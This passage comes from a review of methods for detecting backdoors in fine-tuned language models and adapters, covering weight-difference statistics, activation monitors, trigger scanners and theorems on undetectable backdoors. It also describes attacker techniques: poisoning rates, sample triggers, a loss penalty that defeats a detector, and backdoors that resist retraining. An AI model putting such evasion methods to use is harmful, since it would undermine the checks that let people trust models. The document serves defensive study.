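Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the raw (unstandardised) scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes. Fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same directions whatever they are trained to do, so a high raw score mostly reflects the base model.

Suppose the token "the" has a raw score of 9, and its scores across pairs of clean models have an average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standardised score is 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 2, a clean average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its standardised score is 10. Although "the" has the higher raw score, only the score for "ledger" is unusual for this model.

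Khilar tried both raw and standardised scores on three models, and only the standardised scores recovered the trigger, which they did every time. The method also recovered a correct token for each of six different triggers, whether the clean models had learned the suspect model's task or an unrelated one. A defender can therefore obtain the baseline fairly easily, using any clean fine-tunes of the right base model.

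### Fourteen out of fourteen

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing and then ran it on newly trained backdoored models. It returned an exact trigger token for all eight models based on SmolLM2, which has 360 million parameters, and all six based on GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for instance, it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. A word from one of the decoy phrases would have counted as a failure.

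The method also succeeded on all six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Khilar excludes them from the total because they learned the task poorly, with clean models answering only 57% of questions correctly, and because the scoring rule was slightly different.

Fourteen out of fourteen is a strong result for a method that never runs the suspect model. But the fourteen models contain only six different trigger phrases, since some of the models differ only in their random seed. The two phrases used with GPT-2 also weren't completely new, because Khilar had used them in experiments that influenced the choice of which layers to scan.

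An auditor who has recovered a token can weaken the attack by deleting that token from every prompt. In a separate test with six triggers, this cut average attack success from 1.00 to 0.05 and left clean accuracy at 0.88. Editing the weights to ignore the token left attack success at 0.10 and clean accuracy at 0.86. In another set of models, one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, which many people would try first, left attack success at 0.99.

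The limits are considerable. The models in the main tests all have at most half a billion parameters, and all learned the same synthetic task about capital cities. The 12.5% poisoning rate is higher than any in *BackdoorBench*. Khilar tried a 1.5-billion-parameter model only with raw scores, which ranked the trigger between 370th and 666th. Raw scores also failed on GPT-2, where standardised ones worked, so it is unclear whether the full method would work on larger models. The method would also miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words. Restoring the scanned weights barely weakened the backdoor, so an auditor can't use a recovered token to identify which weights to repair.

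Khilar also kept the embedding table fixed during training, which removed the most obvious place to look for a trigger. If a real fine-tune has changed that table, a defender can check which tokens' rows moved most. Khilar cites an earlier method that did this for the language model BERT, dividing each word's movement by the logarithm of its frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1.

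The work is a recent preprint by a single author, so it would be good for someone else to reproduce the results. An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it.

### When a different learning rate looks like a backdoor

Khilar also uses the same scores for the simpler task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor at all. A suspect model is flagged if its highest standardised score exceeds the highest score found in held-out clean models. This method flagged every backdoored model.

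At first it also flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and their scores were 5% and 6% above the threshold. The earlier tests had found no false positives, but all their clean models had the same training recipe.

A likely reason is that subtracting one normal fine-tune from another cancels the changes they have in common. Suppose fine-tuning changes a weight by 11 in the reference model and by 10 in another clean model, so the difference is 1. In a clean model trained at a quarter of the learning rate, the same weight might change by 2.5, which leaves a difference of 8.5. This model looks abnormal because it learned less of what fine-tunes usually learn.

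Khilar fixes this by rescaling each model's change from the base before subtracting, so that the change has the typical size for a clean fine-tune in that part of the network. In the example, 2.5 becomes 10 and the difference falls back to 1. After rescaling, the method flagged none of the six clean models and still detected every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. The score of one backdoored model, trained at twice the usual rate, fell from 23 times the threshold to a more sensible 11.

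This correction is useful, but six clean models are very few. Rescaling corrects only the size of a change, and a different optimiser or kind of training data could also alter its direction. The margins were also smaller on other architectures. The lowest score for a backdoored model was 2.2 times the threshold on SmolLM2, 1.96 times on GPT-2 and 1.34 times on Qwen, where the threshold came from a single clean model.

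### Watching for the trigger in use

Weight differences can also help a defender recognise a trigger when somebody uses it. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split each ΔW into simple parts with the singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

If a layer's input is a, each part adds σ_i (v_i · a) u_i to its output. Here v_i determines which inputs the part responds to, u_i is the direction it adds, and σ_i is its strength. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. The small matrix in the earlier example, [[0, 2], [0, 1]], has just one part, with v = (0, 1), u = (0.89, 0.45) and σ = 2.24.

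Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest u directions from each of two matrices per layer, the ones that write the results of the attention and feed-forward parts into the residual stream. They expect these directions to correspond to behaviours that the model learned in fine-tuning. While the model runs, a monitor computes the cosine similarity between the model's activation and each direction for every token in a conversation, and records the lowest and highest values so far. If a new prompt produces a value outside this range, the monitor flags the prompt and widens the range to include the value.

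This method uses the weights to determine where to look, but the defender still has to run the model and observe its behaviour, and can detect a trigger only when a prompt contains one. It flags prompts rather than models, so it can stop an attack on a model in use but can't certify the model beforehand.

If n ordinary prompts come from the same source, the last one has a 1/n chance of having the highest similarity to a given direction and a 1/n chance of having the lowest. With t directions, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. In the experiments on Llama 2 7B, the monitor used 1,160 directions and kept separate ranges for the user's text and the model's, which doubles the bound to about 10% after 45,000 conversations. The measured rates were far lower, partly because an unusual prompt tends to fall outside the previous range in many directions at once.

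The models in these tests had backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Some attackers had trained all the weights. Others had used LoRA, which trains a small add-on called an adapter, or reinforcement learning from poisoned human feedback. False positives here are ordinary conversations from outside the calibration data:

| Training method | What sets off the backdoor | Triggered prompts flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False positives |
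|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | A statement that the year is 2024 | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | Discussion of OpenAI | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| All weights | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
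| All weights | Either of two words | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned feedback | One phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

On MMLU, a set of exam questions, false positives were between 0.07% and 0.39%.

The paper's text gives the detection rate as 93% to 100% across all nine set-ups, but its table includes a rate of 66.7%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this low rate to two of the three trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations and so widen the normal range. That's plausible, but when they repeated the attack with three made-up words, the monitor still flagged only 69.7% by the end of the reply, though the proportion flagged before the reply rose to 52.5%.

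The results also depend on how the attacker trains the backdoor. In an earlier version of the experiment, Zhong and Raghunathan used a small, inconsistent set of examples, as a real attacker might, to train the models in which all weights changed. These models often wrote incoherent text, and the monitor flagged 99%, 56% and 73% of triggered conversations for the three kinds of trigger, compared with 100%, 100% and 93% in the current version.

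The weight directions seem to add information that activations alone don't provide. On five models with poisoned feedback, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried flagging prompts by how much the suspect's activations differed from the base model's. At a false positive rate of 2%, this caught 97%, 96%, 12%, 52% and 20% of triggered prompts, compared with 99% to 100% for the weight directions. Detection was also less reliable without the base model. When they decomposed the suspect's weights alone, detection ranged from perfect on some models to almost random on others.

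They saved several checkpoints of each model in which all weights changed. The backdoors became reliable around step 250, but the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100 for two of the three kinds of trigger. With either-word triggers, it flagged 71% to 84% at step 100 and reached 100% in all three models by step 300. A defender who already knows the trigger could therefore find signs of the poisoning before the backdoor works reliably.

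Honest fine-tuning also produces strong directions, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't identify a backdoor from a direction's strength alone. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three widely used models and examined those with the most extreme similarities to these directions. They found directions related to refusals, mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The method can help show what a company trained its model to do, but it would reveal a backdoor only if some of the conversations contained the trigger. They acknowledge that it isn't robust against an attacker who knows about it.

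### Detecting backdoors in adapters

LoRA keeps the base model's weights fixed and learns the weight change, ΔW, as the product of two narrow matrices. For a matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, an adapter of rank 16 stores 64,000 numbers instead of 4 million. People share hundreds of thousands of these adapters online. Anyone who downloads one can get ΔW without subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's.

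In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) describe each adapter by 20 numbers (five statistics for each of four attention matrices) and train a logistic regression to separate clean adapters from poisoned ones. The classifier was correct on every unseen adapter for three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Getting enough examples is again the obstacle, since the method needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, according to Khilar.

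In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tests a single statistic on models of different sizes. The LoRA adapters in the study turn a language model into a filter for prompt injections, which are texts that try to override another model's instructions. When a prompt begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a reference to an internet standard, the poisoned filter labels it harmless. On Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the attack succeed 100% of the time, and clean accuracy stayed at 96%.

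The statistic measures how unevenly the changes are spread. For each part of the adapter, Lelle computes the norm of ΔW, adjusted for matrix size, and takes the standard deviation of these norms. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model this gave an AUC of 1.00. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen the AUC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic did better than 0.70. At that size, the random seed affected the norms more than the number of poisoned examples did.

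Model size probably isn't the whole explanation for the drop, though the TrojAI programme's findings would fit the idea that weight analysis stops working as models grow. On Llama 3.2, which has only 1 billion parameters, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.56, while the average of the norms separated the six adapters perfectly. Lelle also poisoned some adapters more heavily than others. Those for the 1.5-billion-parameter model had 15 to 24 poisoned examples each, but most of those for the larger model had 3 to 15, which may leave a fainter trace. The drop is good evidence that a statistic chosen on one base model may fail on another, but weaker evidence that model size caused the failure.

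A threshold set for one adapter rank can fail at another, even within the same model. The threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's files, but calibrating a threshold for it requires clean adapters of the same rank. Lelle had only four clean adapters for each of the two Qwen models, too few to set a reliable threshold.

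Lelle also built a detector that runs the model. It puts each of 21 phrases in front of harmful prompts and records how often the filter then labels them harmless. A rate far above average for one phrase, or a high average across all the phrases, suggests a backdoor. The detector caught all 30 poisoned adapters with no false alarms. Removing the exact trigger from the list did not change this result, because the backdoors also responded to other RFC numbers. With no RFC phrases, it caught 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the statistic. The same threshold also worked on the 7-billion-parameter model.

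The behavioural test carried over between model sizes, but it depends on guessing roughly what the trigger looks like. Citations of other standards in the same format activated one heavily poisoned adapter only 17% of the time. When Lelle used a completely different trigger, about an administrator's override, none of the other kinds of phrase activated the backdoor, and looking for a single outlying phrase failed.

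### Searching for triggers by running the model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that extracts candidate triggers from the suspect model instead of guessing them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) presents the full method. Language models tend to memorise training data, and backdoored ones tend to memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner therefore prompts the model with only the special markers that normally begin a conversation. The model's continuation often contains fragments of the poisoned data, including the trigger.

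The scanner then picks out recurring pieces of text and ranks them by how the model reacts to each. When a real trigger is present, its tokens attend mostly to one another and hardly to the rest of the prompt. The model's next word also becomes much more predictable, which the scanner measures by entropy:

H = −(sum over all possible next tokens i of p_i · log p_i)

If ten words are equally likely, the entropy is 2.3 (with natural logarithms). If one word has a probability of 99% and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.08.

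The scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same reply. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models backdoored to write insecure code, which can take many forms. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models.

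Some backdoors leave little trace in the text a model generates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a model whose backdoor responds to users who seem obsessed with a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter book, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. Although the test used plain sampling instead of the full scanner, the result suggests that memorisation may not help find triggers that are a manner of writing rather than a fixed phrase.

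Khilar treats the scanner as the standard that a method based only on weights has to meet, and gives its record as 36 of 41 backdoored models detected with no false positives:

| | Khilar's token statistic | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Suspect's weights, base model and at least six clean fine-tunes | Suspect's weights |
| Does the suspect run? | No | Yes, under 510 sampling settings |
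| Main cost | Training the clean fine-tunes, once per base model | Generating and scoring text, for every suspect |
| Largest model tested | 0.5 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
| Backdoors found | 14 of 14 | 36 of 41 |
| False alarms | 2 of 6 clean models before rescaling, 0 of 6 after | None |

The scores of 14 out of 14 for reading the weights and 36 out of 41 for the scanner don't show that reading the weights is more accurate. A method with the scanner's 88% success rate would get 14 out of 14 about one time in six. Khilar didn't run the scanner on the same models, and the first score is for recovering trigger tokens rather than detecting backdoored models.

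For large language models, the scanner currently has much better support. It also doesn't need an earlier version of the model, so it can find a backdoor that was already in the base model, which subtraction would cancel out. The token statistic is more attractive when an auditor has many fine-tunes of one small base model to check, or doesn't want to run untrusted software.

The two methods could also be combined. Microsoft found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, and that a single token is enough in some models. An auditor could therefore take the top tokens from the weights, add them to the start of ordinary prompts in an isolated environment, and see whether the replies change. This would probably work less well on Khilar's models because their decoy phrases share words with the trigger. The auditor would have to reconstruct more of the trigger.

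## What comparison cannot rule out

Tensor similarity comes closest to a guarantee, because two polynomial networks can't differ only near the trigger. The difference between their polynomials is itself a polynomial. If it were zero throughout some region of inputs, however small, all its derivatives there would be zero too, and so would all its coefficients. A backdoor in a polynomial network therefore changes the output almost everywhere. A backdoor in a ReLU network can leave the output unchanged away from the trigger, because a function like max(0, x − 5) is exactly zero for every x below 5.

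A region in this sense must allow movement in every direction. Pictures whose corner is always dark don't form such a region, so a term like x_1x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are corner pixels, can still be zero on all the clean data.

### A strong trigger with a faint trace

The change away from the trigger may still be tiny on average, as the following calculation shows. (It isn't taken from any of the papers.) Suppose the old network computes f = x_0 and the new one computes

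g = x_0 + c · x_1x_2…x_k

where x_1 to x_k are features that all equal 2 when the trigger is present. If the attacker wants the trigger to add 3 to the output, c must be 3/2ᵏ. On inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, x_0 and the added term are uncorrelated, and the averages of their squares are 1 and c². The Gaussian similarity, which measures agreement on such inputs, is therefore 1/√(1 + c²).

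| Features in the trigger (k) | c | Gaussian similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.983 |
| 8 | 0.012 | 0.99993 |
| 16 | 0.00005 | 0.999999999 |

The trigger is equally strong in every row. If clean updates typically lower the similarity to 0.999, nobody will notice the further drop of 0.00007 from an eight-feature backdoor. The plain version of tensor similarity, with full symmetrisation, is even less sensitive, giving a similarity of 0.99999999 for eight features.

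Multiplying eight features together takes three bilinear layers. A network with one layer, like the house-number classifier, could use (x_1 + … + x_8)² instead. This also equals 256 when the trigger is present, so c is the same, but the similarity is 0.987. A trigger is therefore harder to hide this way in a shallow network, but a high score still doesn't rule one out.

A defender could make the measure more sensitive by spreading out the random inputs. Doubling their standard deviation lowers the similarity for the eight-feature backdoor from 0.99993 to 0.55. But it also magnifies any harmless changes that a clean update makes to products of many features. And the defender doesn't know which spread would suit the trigger.

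Ordinary poisoned training may not produce such a well-hidden term, and in the house-number experiment it evidently didn't. But an attacker who controls the training can hide a backdoor deliberately. Khilar poisoned eight models while adding the token statistic to the loss as a penalty. The method didn't recover the trigger from any of them, although attack success was still 1.00 and clean accuracy hadn't changed. In all eight, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places the method scans, but another token had the highest score overall. A defender could respond by considering several candidates, and the attacker could then penalise those as well.

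### Backdoors that no test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that, in some settings, no efficient test can find a backdoor planted by a malicious trainer. The trainer delivers a finished classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can slightly alter any input to change the classifier's answer. A test is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

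Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, remove the restriction to efficient tests for one class of deep networks. The results differ in what the defender can examine and in what they assume:

| Result | Networks covered | What the defender has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, from queries | Any classifier | Unlimited queries to the original and the backdoored version, efficient tests | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
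| Goldwasser and colleagues, from weights | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random weights, using cosines or ReLU | All the weights and the training data, efficient tests | Certain problems about lattices (for cosines) or finding hidden patterns in random data (for ReLU) are hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer, whole-number inputs and limits on how much later layers can stretch or shrink distances | All the weights, unlimited computation | None for undetectability |

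The result on queries means that no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which the two versions' outputs differ, even with both versions available. This limit applies to random testing and to searches like Lie Detector's. But Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the mechanism from someone who reads the weights, so a defender who compares weights might see that the trainer had added something but be unable to activate it.

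Bogdanov and colleagues measure undetectability by total variation distance, which limits how well any test can tell backdoored models from clean ones. If the distance is 0.1 and half of the models are backdoored, no test can be right more than 55% of the time. For a first layer that compresses n inputs into m numbers, the distance is roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of about this size, so the backdoor is not perfectly hidden.

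Their backdoor also differs from others in the poisoning literature. It lets the attacker change any input a great deal while barely changing the output, but it doesn't produce a chosen target class. The cryptographic assumptions are needed only to prove that nobody else can efficiently find such pairs of inputs.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe two further extensions. One makes backdoors in pretrained image classifiers computationally undetectable. The other covers a class of neural networks and language models, but it is far from practical and requires even models without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

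In the results where the defender can read the weights, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers that determine the first layer, and all later training is honest. No update inserts the backdoor, so a defender who compares checkpoints will find only ordinary training.

If a defender's trusted checkpoint predates the attack, replacing the random layer with a backdoored one would leave an obvious weight difference, because that layer should stay exactly the same in later versions. These constructions therefore show that a model can have an undetectable backdoor from the beginning, but not that an attacker can add one undetectably to a trusted model whose weights the defender still has.

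### Catching the trigger when it is used

A defender doesn't necessarily have to judge a model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when it is possible to recognise a triggered input as it arrives. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class of functions.
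2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, at even odds, and has to tell which.

A defender with unlimited computation has a chance of error of ε times the class's VC dimension, up to a constant factor and a maximum of one half. Here ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the chance of error is around one in a million.

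The defender learns a replacement function from the suspect function's answers on a random sample small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs. The replacement then predicts the answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the result differs from the suspect function's answer.

A defender with limited computation can still protect any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples. Some classes are easier to defend than to learn. For decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defender can check how deep in the tree the input ends up, because a backdoor that affects few inputs requires a deep branch.

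Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for all circuits of polynomial size. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, along with a form of obfuscation that hides which of two equivalent programs was obfuscated. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under these assumptions no efficient defence can work on every network an attacker might build.

The defender in this game never has both functions. A defender with a trusted copy of f could win trivially by running both functions on the input and rejecting it if the answers differ. The same check catches even the query-proof backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. Nobody without the key can find a triggered input in advance, but when the attacker uses one to change an answer, the old and new models give different answers.

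Checking a new model's answers against those of a trusted earlier version may be the most useful way to use the earlier version. But if an update legitimately changes 2% of answers, the check flags those too. It also doesn't help when the new model has learned a class that the old one lacks, and for a language model the defender would have to decide which differences between two replies matter.

The positive results also require a random trigger, whereas real attackers usually choose their own. Christiano and colleagues note that inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger in the game. They suggest that access to the whole training process might give the defender enough information to make up for obfuscation, but leave this as an open problem.

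### Do the theorems cover poisoned data?

The impossibility results assume an attacker who builds the model or controls the randomness in its training. Someone who can only slip poisoned examples into a company's dataset has far less control. Based on existing detection methods, Goldwasser and colleagues think such an attacker probably couldn't hide a backdoor as well, but they don't prove it.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a related claim about attacks in which the verifier affects training only through the labels on the examples. The verifier is the rule that separates triggered inputs from all others, such as "the prompt contains Quartz ledger:".

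If such an attack works, training on labelled examples has produced a model that misbehaves on new triggered inputs and behaves normally on others. The training procedure is therefore a learning algorithm for distinguishing triggered inputs from others. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and will get a rule that distinguishes them just as accurately.

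Poisoned labels therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn, and the defender could also learn any rule they do install. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key would also have to reach the weights through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, a list was a trigger if multiplying each number by a secret weight, adding the results and dividing by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512.

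With 10,000 triggered training examples, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. Neither did better than guessing on the hard rule. Three published attacks on text models gave similar results. In one of them, HiddenKiller, the attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's was 84%.

These results support the theorem, but the attacker had some success even with the hard rule. The models had partly memorised the rule's training examples, and on those examples they separated triggered lists from others with 82% to 87% accuracy. An attacker who needs only one working trigger could reuse a memorised list, even though the attack is unsuccessful by the theorem's definition.

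The theorem's most important premise is that the defender has labelled examples, including triggered ones. A defender with thousands of triggered inputs would already know about the backdoor. Kaneko acknowledges that the theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor, and treats obtaining the examples as a separate problem.

Kaneko also tried to obtain examples with Piccolo, a trigger inversion method, when the trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to be present. With one or two strings, Piccolo's examples were as useful as real ones. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko gave Piccolo the exact reply that the attacker had trained the model to produce, which a real defender might not know.

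Finding a trigger can also be much harder than recognising one. A defender who has the backdoored model and knows what misbehaviour looks like can recognise a trigger by running the model on it, but first needs to find an input to try. With Goldwasser and colleagues' query-proof backdoors, anyone can watch the model's answer change on a triggered input, but only the holder of the key can create such an input, so a copy of the verifier doesn't automatically give the defender a trigger.

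Khilar presents the token statistic as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim. But Khilar's auditor has no triggered examples, so the theorem doesn't explain why the statistic works or imply that it will work on other poisoned models.

The premise about labels fits a supplier who sends mislabelled data to a company that does its own training. It excludes attackers who optimise the training inputs to suit a secret rule or edit the weights directly. Training in-house also protects the company from Khilar's penalty attack, which requires changing the loss. None of these theorems settles whether a defender without triggered examples can always detect a backdoor from poisoned labels.

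A clean earlier version does help with one part of Kaneko's argument, because the defender can rerun the attacker's procedure only with the model from which the poisoned training started.

### When the reference is poisoned

Christiano and colleagues use an example to show how much depends on trusting the reference. One function outputs 1 only on input a, another outputs 1 only on input b, and both output 0 everywhere else. Either could be a backdoored version of the other, and nothing in the functions themselves determines which one has the backdoor. The game in their paper avoids this problem by making the attacker choose the original function f before the trigger is picked at random.

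Most measures used to compare networks, including the matrix cosine, CKA, tensor similarity and the length of ΔW, stay the same when the two versions are swapped. If honest retraining removed a backdoor from a poisoned reference, the scores would be the same as for the reverse update that inserted it, so the defender might reject the cleaner model.

A company may also use each accepted update as the reference for the next comparison. Any poisoned update that its test misses then becomes part of the reference, and later comparisons can't reveal it. Comparing every version with the original trusted model avoids this, but legitimate changes then accumulate, and Pasini and colleagues attribute MIST's extra false alarms to that accumulation. A company could make both comparisons, using the recent version to detect small changes and the original to look for anything it had missed.

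Retraining a doubtful reference on clean data may not make it safe. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent. An owner would probably notice the conversion, because fine-tuning would leave every weight as it was. But they find that most natural versions of their backdoor that queries can't detect survive gradient descent without such a conversion.

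Some defences don't require deciding whether a model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one that averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of each input, which neutralises triggers that are small compared with the noise. Stronger noise gives more protection but makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger.

To trust a reference, a defender needs to know how it was made. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could supply the random numbers for training and require a proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm correctly. Producing such a proof currently takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and neither the proof nor replicated training can detect poison in the customer's own data.
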